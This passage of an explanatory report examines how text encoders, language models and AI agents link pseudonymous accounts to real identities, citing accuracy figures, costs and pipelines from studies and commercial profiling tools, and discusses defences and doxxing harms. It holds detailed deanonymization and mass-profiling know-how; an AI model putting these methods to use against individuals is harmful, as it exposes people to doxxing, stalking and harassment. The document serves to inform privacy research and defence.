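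The scores are also a poor guide to whether a match is correct. Suppose the next query describes a web developer in London who likes football and cooking and has no account in the collection. The closest candidate might still score 0.93, because so many people fit that description. A cut-off low enough to accept the engineer's true match at 0.83 would also accept this false one.

Lermen and colleagues found both problems when they tried to link Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones. They took people with at least three years of activity and divided each person's comments into an earlier and a later profile, discarding a year of comments in between. They then tried to match 5,000 earlier profiles to their later counterparts in a pool of 10,000. The true match ranked first by similarity for about 60% of queries and in the top 15 for about 80%.

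They then added 5,000 people with no match in the pool and sorted all 10,000 queries by the similarity of their closest candidate. This was barely better than a random order at putting the people who had a match near the top, so similarity was a poor measure of confidence.

To get a better measure, they ran a tournament between the proposed matches. A small language model looked at two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. After 15 rounds, each match had a rating, much like a chess player's. The table shows what each stage added to recall:

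| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Search and selection by a language model | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Search, selection and tournament | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

At 99% precision, choosing from the shortlist added only about 4 percentage points, while the tournament added 18, so judging which matches to trust helped more than picking better ones. The same may be true of the Hacker News test. The reasoning stage there both picked matches and supplied the confidence scores, so the increase from 4.4% to 45.1% combines the two effects.

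The encoder limits what the later stages can achieve. In about a fifth of cases, the true match was outside the top 15, so reasoning about the shortlist could not recover it. A longer shortlist would include more of the true matches, but there would be more to read.

The tournament needs a large batch of matches to compare, so it suits someone trying to unmask thousands of people better than a stalker pursuing one. It also doesn't always help, since in a separate test on film discussions it gave lower recall than asking a strong language model to rate its confidence.

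### How much people have to share

That film test most closely resembles the original Netflix attack. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both r/movies, the largest film community, and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. A language model turned the posts into film reviews with titles, estimated ratings and dates, and the attack used only those reviews.

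Recall was low overall, at 8.5% for 90% precision and 2.8% for 99%, although the classical baseline found nobody at 99%. It rose steeply with the number of films that a person had mentioned in both places:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

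These figures come from the full method with high-effort reasoning, so they measure how identifiable people are rather than how good the encoder is. People with ten films in common probably also wrote longer and more distinctive reviews, which may explain part of the rise. The test left out people with no films in common, and an attack based on film tastes could not have matched them.

Two accounts are therefore fairly hard to link if their owner discusses only a few films on each. Most people's posts reveal more than that, and a mention of a job or a town can rule out many more candidates than an opinion about a popular film.

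### When most people have no match

In all the recall figures so far, every query had a true match somewhere in the pool. Real searches are different, since many people on LinkedIn have never had a Hacker News account. An attacker who can't tell which people are missing will match some of them to strangers. Lermen and colleagues express precision as a function of π, the share of queries that have a match:

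precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the same as recall. FMR, the false match rate, is how often the attacker names the wrong account when a true match exists. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is how often the attacker names any account when no true match exists. As matches become rarer, the FPIR term dominates. With an invented recall of 40% and both error rates at 1%, precision changes as follows:

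| Share of queries with a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| All | 98% |
| Half | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

Lermen and colleagues report a much better result for their attack on the split Reddit histories. When only one query in 10,000 had a match, search and reasoning still reached about 9% recall at 90% precision. They left the tournament out of this analysis because its ratings depend on which other queries are in the batch.

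That result is fragile. Out of a million queries, 100 would have a match, and a recall of 9% would give nine correct links. For 90% precision, the attacker could make only one wrong link in the million queries. But the experiment included just 5,000 queries without a match. One wrong guess among those would put the FPIR at 1 in 5,000, and the formula would give a precision of about 4%.

The result therefore depends on the attack having made no wrong guesses in those 5,000 cases. That record is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, which would reduce precision to 1.5%. Confirming the claim would take millions of unmatched queries.

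An attacker can often raise π by choosing whom to search for. An employer who knows that one of 40 staff runs a critical anonymous account starts with a π of 1 in 40, far higher than it would be in a search of everyone on LinkedIn.

### Larger pools

Recall also falls as the number of candidates grows, because more strangers resemble the person by chance. Lermen and colleagues repeated the Hacker News test with pools of different sizes and fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size. The last three rows of this table are extrapolations from that line, all at 90% precision:

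| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (extrapolated) | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

Recall falls by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool when reasoning is used, and by about 14 when the encoder works alone. At this level of precision, the encoder alone would probably fail on a large forum but still work in a school, a company or a small online community.

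The extrapolated figures deserve little weight. The fit uses six pool sizes, and the largest extrapolation is for a pool more than a thousand times bigger than any tested. Even within the tested range, the line predicts 54% recall for search alone with 1,000 candidates, compared with the measured 48%. For 10 million candidates, it predicts negative recall, which is impossible, so the true relationship can't be a straight line over the whole range.

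For the split Reddit histories, a similar line through the results at three pool sizes predicts about 35% recall with a million candidates. Lermen and colleagues call that estimate coarse, with large margins of error. An attacker can partly avoid the problem by first filtering the pool, for example to accounts that mention a particular city.

### How closely the tests resemble real targets

Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profiles have probably been more open about their employer and city than someone who opened an anonymous account to complain about their employer. Removing names and links afterwards doesn't remove the other details they shared. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overestimate recall for this reason, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar in real attacks.

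Even if the number of wrong guesses stayed the same, precision would fall along with recall. At 99% precision, the Hacker News attack made about 445 correct links and four or five wrong ones. If it correctly linked only 50 guarded users and made the same number of mistakes, its precision would be about 92%.

The split Reddit histories avoid this selection problem, but both halves come from the same account, whereas someone who opens a second account may do so to write about something else. Each half also had at least 100 comments before filtering, so the test provides little evidence about throwaway accounts with only a few posts.

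Memorization could also have inflated the results. The language models were probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts, and might have identified some users from memorized text rather than by inference. Lermen and colleagues point out that more reasoning effort improved recall, which memorization alone wouldn't explain. This is only moderate evidence, because extra reasoning might also help a model use memorized information. The researchers also suspect that LinkedIn profiles were not in the training data, which would make a model less likely to have memorized the link between the two accounts.

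One reader of *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, objected in a reply that the test subjects weren't trying to stay anonymous. Another thought the most realistic test was the one that used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had redacted before publishing. Lermen and colleagues gave profiles of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research to an AI agent with web access. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct after checking by hand.

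The same kind of agent also identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from profiles without direct identifiers, at 90% precision and for $1 to $4 per profile. These agents searched the web instead of using the four-stage method, so their success is hard to attribute to an encoder. The search engines they used may rely on embeddings, but nobody outside the companies that run them can measure how much the embeddings contributed.

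Lermen and colleagues' results support the claim that people who write a lot about their own lives under a pseudonym are at serious risk if they also have a detailed profile under their real name. This is narrower than their conclusion that pseudonymity no longer gives people meaningful protection online. Even in the Hacker News test, where subjects had linked their own accounts, the attack missed more than half of them at 99% precision.

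### Other tests from 2026

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data, so their experiments would be difficult to repeat, but later work has tested related attacks. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix ratings, using AI agents that could run code but had no web access. Given two approximate ratings and a pool of 1,000 subscribers, an agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, and one running Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time. The original method succeeded 56.0% or 60.2% of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed.

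With eight ratings, both agents and the original method scored at least 97%. The agents' main advantage was that they needed only general instructions in plain English, while Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed a scoring system by hand. The agents also didn't need a text encoder, because the data was already structured and the pool was small.

Encoders can also help an attacker identify the items that people rated when a company has hidden the items' names. Recommendation systems increasingly represent a film or product by the embedding of its description. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, matched such embeddings to descriptions from other sources by cosine similarity, and the correct item tended to rank near the top. The attack worked best when the attacker's text overlapped with the original, but it also worked with independently written descriptions. Once an attacker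 knows which items a person rated, a few ratings can be enough to identify the person.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on encoders alone. It examines services that hide users' identities from chatbot companies by passing on their messages without names or internet addresses. A company could still compare an anonymous conversation with its registered users' past conversations. Pham and colleagues simulated this by embedding real conversations, without first having a language model summarise them, and looking for the known users' conversations closest to each anonymous one.

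They set the cut-off so that the attack wrongly matched no more than 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on record. In a collection of programming conversations, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 known users, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. In a much larger collection of general chatbot conversations, it did so for up to about 10% of the roughly 500 to 1,500 known users in each test, compared with at most 1% for random guessing. The attack generally linked a smaller share of known users when their earlier conversations were older.

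The 10% figure is less alarming once false matches are counted. If a service had equal numbers of known and unknown users, an attack that identified 10% of the known ones and wrongly matched 10% of the unknown ones would make at least as many false identifications as true ones. The programming result is stronger, but it comes from a few dozen people, who may have been easy to link because they kept returning to the same projects.

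Pham and colleagues also compared the encoder with a much older technique, which counts how often each sequence of four characters appears. The encoder did better on the programming conversations. On the general ones, character counts combined with a simple classifier matched or slightly beat the encoder at stricter cut-offs. An attacker without an encoder would therefore have lost little on that collection. A language model had improved the matches in the Hacker News test, but early attempts to do the same with these conversations didn't help, perhaps because a typical conversation contained only about 50 words from the user.

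Rewriting the conversations did little to reduce the number of people the attack identified. One tool pushed every message towards the same formal style, and another replaced names with placeholders and removed signatures, emoji and catchphrases. These changes had little effect partly because linking a single conversation was enough to count someone as identified, so a defence had to work on all of that person's conversations. The tools also left the subject matter largely intact, so someone who asked every week about the same unusual software project could still be linked by that topic.

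## Linking accounts by writing style

Matching by content fails when someone keeps the subjects of two accounts entirely separate. But their writing habits, such as where they put commas or how long their sentences run, may still be the same on both. Developers train authorship encoders to place texts with the same habits close together, whatever their subject. The operator can then run the usual nearest-neighbour search to find a person's other accounts.

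*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (Kim, Zhang and Jurgens, 2025) gives examples of when its encoder could and could not link Amazon reviews by the same customer. One customer reviewed a video-chat product and a camera, both in long strings of words with almost no punctuation. Given the first review, the encoder ranked the second as the best match. Another customer praised a hunting stand, partly in capital letters, and described a children's book in ordinary prose. The encoder ranked the correct review 12,018th out of about 12,300.

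### How LUAR learns to recognise authors

LUAR is the authorship encoder that later researchers most often build on or compare their models with. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained its main version on comments by a million Reddit users. Each training step has four parts:

1. The software picks 128 authors at random and takes two collections of comments by each, which makes 256 collections.
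2. It samples between one and 16 comments from each collection and cuts a 32-token excerpt from each comment.
3. The encoder turns each collection's excerpts into a single embedding of 512 numbers.
4. Training moves the two collections by each author closer together and pushes them away from the other 254.

The loss is the same contrastive loss that general-purpose encoders use, with the temperature τ set to 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. A stranger whose similarity is 0.05 below the true match's has only 1/148 of its weight in the formula, so training concentrates on the strangers whose writing the encoder scores as most similar to the author's.

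Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained versions on Amazon reviews and on fan fiction, and tested all three on authors left out of the training. The figures are top-eight rates, meaning the share of searches in which the right author appeared among the eight closest results:

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
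| Amazon | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Fan fiction | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |

The Amazon test had about 35,000 candidates and the fan fiction test had 16,456. The encoder received up to 16 excerpts per person in the Reddit and Amazon tests, and whole stories in the fan fiction test.

The Reddit version kept most of its accuracy on other sites, while the other two lost most of theirs on Reddit. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this partly to the Reddit dataset's larger size and partly to its variety. Reddit users write about many subjects, so an encoder can't learn to recognise them by topic alone. Amazon customers seem easier to recognise by topic. Word counts had a top-eight rate of 31.6% on Amazon but 10.3% on Reddit, so some of the 82.5% probably comes from each person repeatedly reviewing the same kinds of product.

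The amount of text also matters. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested LUAR on blogs and measured how often a pair of texts by one author scored higher than a pair by two different authors. The rate was 76% with one post per text and 96% with five. Even 96% is too low to identify someone in a large crowd. If that rate held in a pool of 10,000 strangers, an average of about 400 of them would outrank the right person, though many searches would do much better and some far worse.

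### Keeping topic out of the comparison

Much of the work since LUAR is part of HIATUS, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to IARPA's *HIATUS* page, the programme began in late 2022 and was planned to last 45 months. It funds systems that identify authors and systems that disguise them, and tests the two against each other.

The University of Southern California, a HIATUS contractor, developed an encoder called SADIRI. In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) describe two changes to how they chose training texts. For each author, they used a general-purpose encoder to find the two documents least alike in subject, and dropped the author if even those had a cosine similarity above 0.2. They also filled each batch with authors who had written at least one similar document. The encoder then had to match a person's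 texts on different subjects while telling apart different people's texts on the same subject.

They tested SADIRI on a HIATUS collection of about 38,000 English documents in five genres, including board game reviews, news stories and forum answers. Some of the authors had written in several genres at the programme's request. The table shows top-eight rates when the query and the target came from the same genre and from different ones:

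| Training method | Same genre | Different genres |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, random batches | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| The same, with content words replaced by their parts of speech | 45.9% | 19.9% |
| Random pairs, batches of similar authors | 71.3% | 31.1% |
| Dissimilar pairs, batches of similar authors (SADIRI) | 66.4% | 36.7% |

SADIRI's rate fell by almost half when the genre changed. Training on dissimilar pairs improved matching across genres but worsened it within a genre, where a person's favourite subjects are useful evidence. Someone searching for a second account on the same forum would therefore do better with an encoder whose output still partly reflects topic.

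Removing all the content words made the results worse, probably because word choice is also part of a person's style. Kim and colleagues had more success hiding only a random share of the less common words during training, which raised the top-eight rate in unfamiliar English sources from 14.6% to 16.2%.

A more recent method removes topic inside the model. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, first had a language model rewrite texts as style-neutral statements. They trained a small add-on on these statements and used it to find the directions in the model's internal numbers that mostly carry content. If x is a list of those numbers and the columns of V are the content directions, the method replaces x with:

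x′ = x − V(Vᵀx)

This removes the part of x that lies along the content directions. The system was up to 29% more accurate than the best earlier method on three benchmarks. However, it is a classifier that chooses only among the authors it was trained on, so an operator would have to retrain it to look for someone new.

None of these methods separates style from topic completely. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which examined LUAR-type encoders, says that a full separation may be impossible.

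### Searching across genres

In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) built a successor to SADIRI by adapting much larger language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, into authorship encoders. They added a second model, a reranker, that reads the query alongside each of the top 100 results and reorders them.

In one example, the query is a guide to making a curtain tie-back, and the right match is the same writer's news story about an earthquake. The collection also contains another person's guide to making a rug, which a search by topic would rank higher.

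Every query in their tests had at least one match, always in a different genre. The longer documents had a median of 581 words, with 31,000 to 34,000 candidates per search. The shorter ones had a median of 206 words and about 7,400 candidates. These are the top-eight rates:

| Method | Longer documents | Shorter documents |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| General-purpose encoder (SBERT) | 0.2% | 0.7% |
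| LUAR | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| SADIRI | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| SADIRI-V2, 12 billion parameters | 42.1% | 59.9% |
| SADIRI-V2 with reranker | 48.3% | 68.4% |

The general-purpose encoder found almost nobody, so an ordinary search model of that generation is of little use for recognising style across genres. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues found a similar result with E5 on academic papers in *HALvest-Contrastive* (2026). E5's average cosine similarity was only 0.03 higher for pairs of passages by the same authors than for pairs by different authors. The gap was 0.30 for an encoder trained on authorship.

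Even the best system is far from naming a person reliably. Agarwal and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives each search one point if the right author comes first, half a point for second place, a third for third, and so on, then averages the points. SADIRI-V2 with its reranker scored 0.31 on the longer documents, so the right author came first in at most 31% of searches, and accusing the top result would have been wrong at least two times in three.

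The tests may also be easier than real searches. Small groups of writers, 114 for the longer documents and 37 for the shorter ones, wrote both the queries and the matches on commission, while most of the other candidates came from the web. The commissioned texts may share features that helped the encoder rule out web texts.

Accuracy can fall almost to chance when the kind of writing changes more sharply. Kulumba and colleagues trained an encoder on academic papers and tested it on fan fiction. The task was to pick which of two passages was by the same author as a third. The encoder was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that kept many small embeddings per passage instead of averaging them into one reached 74%.

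### Other languages

Kim and colleagues trained one encoder on text by about 4.5 million authors in 36 languages. Each training batch contained only one language, because in a mixed batch the encoder could tell many authors apart by language without learning anything about style. The test included two documents by each person, and the encoder had to use one to find the other.

The top-eight rate was 55.5% among 8,944 writers of French, 55.4% among 2,192 writers of Farsi and 72.7% among 176 writers of Georgian. It averaged 39.2% in languages not in the training data. The rate for English was much lower, at about 20%, partly because some of the pools were far bigger. The Reddit pool alone had about 246,000 authors.

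All the non-English text came from Wikipedia, including its discussion pages, so these results provide little evidence of how well the encoder would work on social media in those languages. Kim and colleagues also assumed that each person writes in only one language, and say it is unclear whether the encoder can link a person's writing across two. The answer matters for exiles who, for example, post under a pseudonym in Farsi and under their own name in English.

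### Which authorship encoders people can download

Anyone can download LUAR from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's code repository links to the files there. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) used a version hosted on the site and reports that this version was trained on over 300 million comments by a million Reddit users. Kim and colleagues have also released their multilingual encoder on Hugging Face.

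Agarwal and colleagues provide no download link for SADIRI-V2, the strongest of these systems across genres, but they describe how they built it from openly released language models. Training the largest encoder took about 15 hours on four workstation GPUs. A small organisation could therefore afford the hardware, but it would also need a large collection of texts labelled by author.

### Forensics, plagiarism and fake accounts

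People identified authors by style long before computers. Agarwal and colleagues trace the practice back to at least 1440, when Lorenzo Valla showed that the *Donation of Constantine*, a supposed Roman imperial decree, was a forgery. They also mention its role in the Unabomber investigation. Rivera Soto and colleagues list plagiarism detection, content moderation and forensic analysis among the uses of newer methods. A university could, for example, check whether a student's dissertation matches their earlier essays.

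An authorship encoder could also expose networks of fake accounts. If one person writes the posts for 50 supposed voters, the encoder may place the accounts unusually close together even if each has its own topics and backstory. HIATUS's manager told the news site Nextgov, in an interview published by Defense One (2022), that the programme could help to track disinformation campaigns and combat human trafficking. IARPA's page gives no results for either aim.

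Many fake accounts now post text written by language models, and authorship encoders can also help detect it. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their encoder's embeddings to separate human from machine writing, and it was 89.9% accurate across 11 languages. The best of the other encoders they tried reached 89.4%.

Courts and moderators need the reasons for a match as well as a score. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't identify the features behind a match, which makes it hard to tell whether a result depends on style or on something specific to the training data. For this reason, HIATUS requires its systems to explain their results.

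### Models that already know the writer

An authorship encoder needs samples of a person's writing to compare with a text, but the newest language models can sometimes name the writer without them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates.

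Desai and colleagues' largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor who wrote them had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. When the researchers gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

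Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. Its accuracy depended heavily on how active the user had been in that community over the previous year:

| Posts and comments in the past year | Correct username |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

The models rely on information about people from their training. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. More reasoning helped most with people it rated as slightly familiar. For Reddit accounts in that group, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

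Fable 5.2's reported confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether its answers were correct. On the public texts, about a quarter of its answers had a reported confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were correct, so an attacker could discard the rest.

These results don't measure style alone. In a test on 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of the papers when given five topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Much of its success could therefore have come from knowing who works on which topics. Reviews of papers also reveal a lot about the reviewer's expertise, and some cite the reviewer's own work.

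A model that can recognise a writer's style can also imitate it. Opus 5.5 wrote imitations of 166 Reddit users whom it had rated as familiar and recognised from their real comments. For 74 of them, it then attributed at least one of its imitations to the real user. A confident match is therefore weak evidence against anyone whom someone might want to frame.

### Little-known writers

Most people have not published enough for a language model to recognise them. Fable 5.2 identified 8% of comments from unfamiliar Reddit accounts at its highest reasoning setting and none at lower settings. Someone who has written only work emails and a few anonymous posts is probably safe from this kind of guess for now.

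A little-known writer may not be safe from an authorship encoder. Rivera Soto and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all tested their encoders on people who were not in the training data, so being obscure gives no protection. A lack of writing samples under the person's real name does protect them, but an employer, a former partner or the administrator of a private group may already have plenty.

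Encoders aren't necessarily the greater threat in every such case. If a manager suspects that one of 40 employees wrote a text, a language model could read writing samples from all 40. Earlier researchers found that language models can judge whether two texts have the same author, although Agarwal and colleagues point out that the models may have relied on shared topics. Desai and colleagues did not give their models any samples or test an authorship encoder on the same texts, so their results can't show whether a language model or an encoder would be more accurate.

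Encoders have a clearer advantage in large collections. As in the Hacker News test, they produce a shortlist, so a slower model doesn't have to read millions of pairs of texts. Agarwal and colleagues combined an encoder with a reranker for this reason, and a language model could replace the reranker. For little-known writers in a large pool, the encoder is probably still the main threat, because without it the search would take too much computation to attempt.

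The encoder performs worse when the texts it compares are from different genres, such as work emails and angry forum posts. In the SADIRI tests, its score fell from 66.4% to 36.7% across genres, with documents of at least 350 words. The results would probably be much worse with only a few short posts.

### Rewriting and other defences

A writer can ask a language model to reword a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. They then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to identify the authors:

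| Texts | Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | About 41% | About 15% |
| Published peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | About 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting helped most with the private reviews and least with stories and papers. It can't hide a plot or a research topic, and it does little to protect well-known writers. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model identified who wrote 32 of them before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

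Letting a model write more of the text may hide the author better. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the published peer reviews that an AI-text detector had not labelled as AI-written. For the reviews labelled as AI-written, the models identified the reviewer for only 1 to 4%. This comparison is not controlled, because reviewers who used AI may also have been less well known.

Desai and colleagues tested rewriting only against language models. Rewriting might work better against an authorship encoder, which depends more on style. But it did little to stop even a general-purpose encoder in Pham and colleagues' study of chatbot conversations, and an operator could respond by training the authorship encoder on rewritten texts. The writer also has to show the original text to another company, unless they run the model on their own computer.

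Writers can also limit how much text there is to compare. LUAR was far less accurate with one blog post than with five, so several short-lived accounts should be harder to link than one long-running account. Using each account for a different subject and kind of writing helps too. Deleting old posts keeps them out of future encoder searches, unless someone has already copied them, but it doesn't remove what existing language models have learned from them.

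## From a match to doxxing and harassment

Linking two accounts doesn't expose anyone by itself. The person who made the match still has to check it, find out more about the target and publish the results. Much of the harm then comes from strangers who read what was published. Suppose someone matches a nurse's anonymous complaints about her hospital to a profile under her real name:

| Step | What it could involve | What an encoder adds |
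|---|---|---|
| Confirming the match | Checking whether both accounts mention the same ward or the same holiday | Some help, by finding posts on the same subject in each account |
| Gathering details | Finding her address, relatives and managers | Little, because people usually look these up by name |
| Publishing | Posting her name and address on a forum | Nothing |
| Others joining in | Strangers threaten her or demand that the hospital dismiss her | Nothing |

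Even at the first step, an encoder saves little time if each account has only a few hundred posts, because a person or a chatbot can read them all. It helps more if the doxxer has a large archive, such as an exported group chat, and wants to find the few messages that reveal where someone lives.

People who post under their real names can also be doxxed. After the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, in September 2025, a website called Expose Charlie's Murderers published the names and employers of people it accused of celebrating his death. Firings, suspensions and harassment followed. The site isn't known to have used a text encoder, but an encoder could help a similar campaign find people who have posted about a subject.

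How much an encoder helps therefore depends on the doxxer's motive. In *Doxxing*, a review of earlier research, Anderson and Wood (2021) identify seven categories of doxxing: extortion, silencing, retribution, control, reputation-building, public interest, and unintentional. A group that wants to silence critics of its cause has to find them first, and a search by meaning could produce a long list. A man who wants to control his former partner already knows who she is, and would need an encoder only to find accounts she has hidden from him.

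### AI agents that investigate people

Gathering details about someone used to take a lot of work, and AI agents can now do much of it. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that searches online sources and writes a dossier on a person. They tested it on people who had agreed to be investigated.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study, that the agent starts with a name and enough information to rule out other people who share it. It can therefore be used once a match has produced a name. The agent had access to social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data, but not to closed government or company systems.

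Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. Both had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering subjects such as their families, relationships and homes:

| | Correct answers | Average cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, smaller budget | 55% | $16 |
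| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost. It also answered 15 questions that none of them could. The investigators were free to use paid databases and AI services, but they couldn't interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case. The size of the saving is also uncertain because there were only seven subjects.

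In the main part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and rated it. A typical dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 to produce. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% of them thought the information could do serious harm. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost $2,160 at the investigators' average rate.

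That estimate is a guess, and most of the people who made it aren't professional investigators. The ratings also leave out more than a third of the people profiled, who might have rated their dossiers differently.

Some findings were things people believed they had kept private. Paleka and colleagues describe how the agent revealed an affair by piecing together the dates of one volunteer's relationships. It worked out another volunteer's home address from a family email domain. It also connected a woman with her father, although neither had written publicly about being related. Deleting one's own posts would give only partial protection, because relatives, employers and friends publish information too.

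Planting false information may not help much either. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a test in which one volunteer's online information contained decoys, including a false birth year and an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent reported that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring their details. Only the invented girlfriend slowed it down, and checking that decoy used just 5% more of the budget.

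Paleka and colleagues tested complete agents with web tools, so their results can't show how much a text encoder would contribute. The agents needed to read pages, follow leads and check sources against each other, none of which an encoder can do.

Simpler investigations can cost even less. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost under $3 per person and got about 93% of its facts correct, compared with 100% for a human expert. A language model without web search produced an average of only 2.9 links and facts, so nearly all the information came from the web rather than from the model's memory.

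Encoders can still reduce the total cost by narrowing down whom to investigate. At $3 each, investigating 100,000 people would cost $300,000. If an encoder first picked out the 100 whose posts best matched a query, the agent's work would cost $300. The saving matters most to someone who wants to expose many members of a group, since a stalker with one target doesn't need it.

Paleka and colleagues argue that ordinary people have had privacy online because investigating them was never worth the effort. The argument is strongest for large campaigns and for people acting on a passing grudge, who would probably not spend 30 hours investigating someone. Someone with a serious obsession might have done the work anyway.

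### Tools for profiling commenters and linking accounts

Some profiling tools are already on sale to the public. The best documented is YouTube-Tools, which 404 Media covered in *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* in May 2025. For about $20 a month, a customer could enter a YouTube username and see that person's comments across many videos. A modified Mistral language model then wrote a report on where the person might live, which languages they spoke and what their politics might be.

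The site claimed to cover 20 billion comments by 1.4 billion users. When 404 Media's reporter tried it on a randomly chosen commenter, the site returned dozens of comments within seconds. The report linked the person to Italy because they had written in Italian and mentioned *X Factor Italia* and Italian cooking, but it identified no clear political position.

404 Media doesn't mention a text encoder, and nothing it describes would require one. Finding all the comments under a username is an exact lookup, which an ordinary database can do, and the language model does the profiling. The collection of comments would be the hardest part for a customer to reproduce.

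The developer said the service was for police, private investigators and journalists, and that it had gone to police in Portugal and Belgium. Its terms allowed only licensed investigators and law enforcement to subscribe, but the reporter got in within minutes using a credit card and an email address. Nobody asked what the account was for. When 404 Media asked for an example of a customer who had been removed, the developer described one who had signed up with a temporary email address and ignored questions about why they wanted the tool. 404 Media also saw evidence that communities focused on harassment had used the developer's other tools, which search people's activity on sites such as Twitch.

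People can get a similar report without a specialised service. In *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments* (2026), Willison describes giving a chatbot a user's last 1,000 comments and asking for a profile, which Willison calls "mildly dystopian". The comments are available for free through a public interface.

A different kind of tool links accounts by writing style. In November 2022, a programmer using the name costco announced a website that listed the Hacker News users whose writing most resembled a given user's (*Show HN*, 2022). Costco reported using it to confirm several suspected second accounts and to find acquaintances' abandoned accounts. The site took a little Python code and an $8 server rental, and costco said its main purpose was to show how easily someone could erode other people's privacy.

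The site isn't known to have used a text encoder. One user guessed that it compared embeddings by cosine similarity, while another had expected it to count short sequences of text. Either approach could produce such a list, so the site is better evidence that linking accounts was already easy in 2022 than that encoders made it easy.

### Wrong matches

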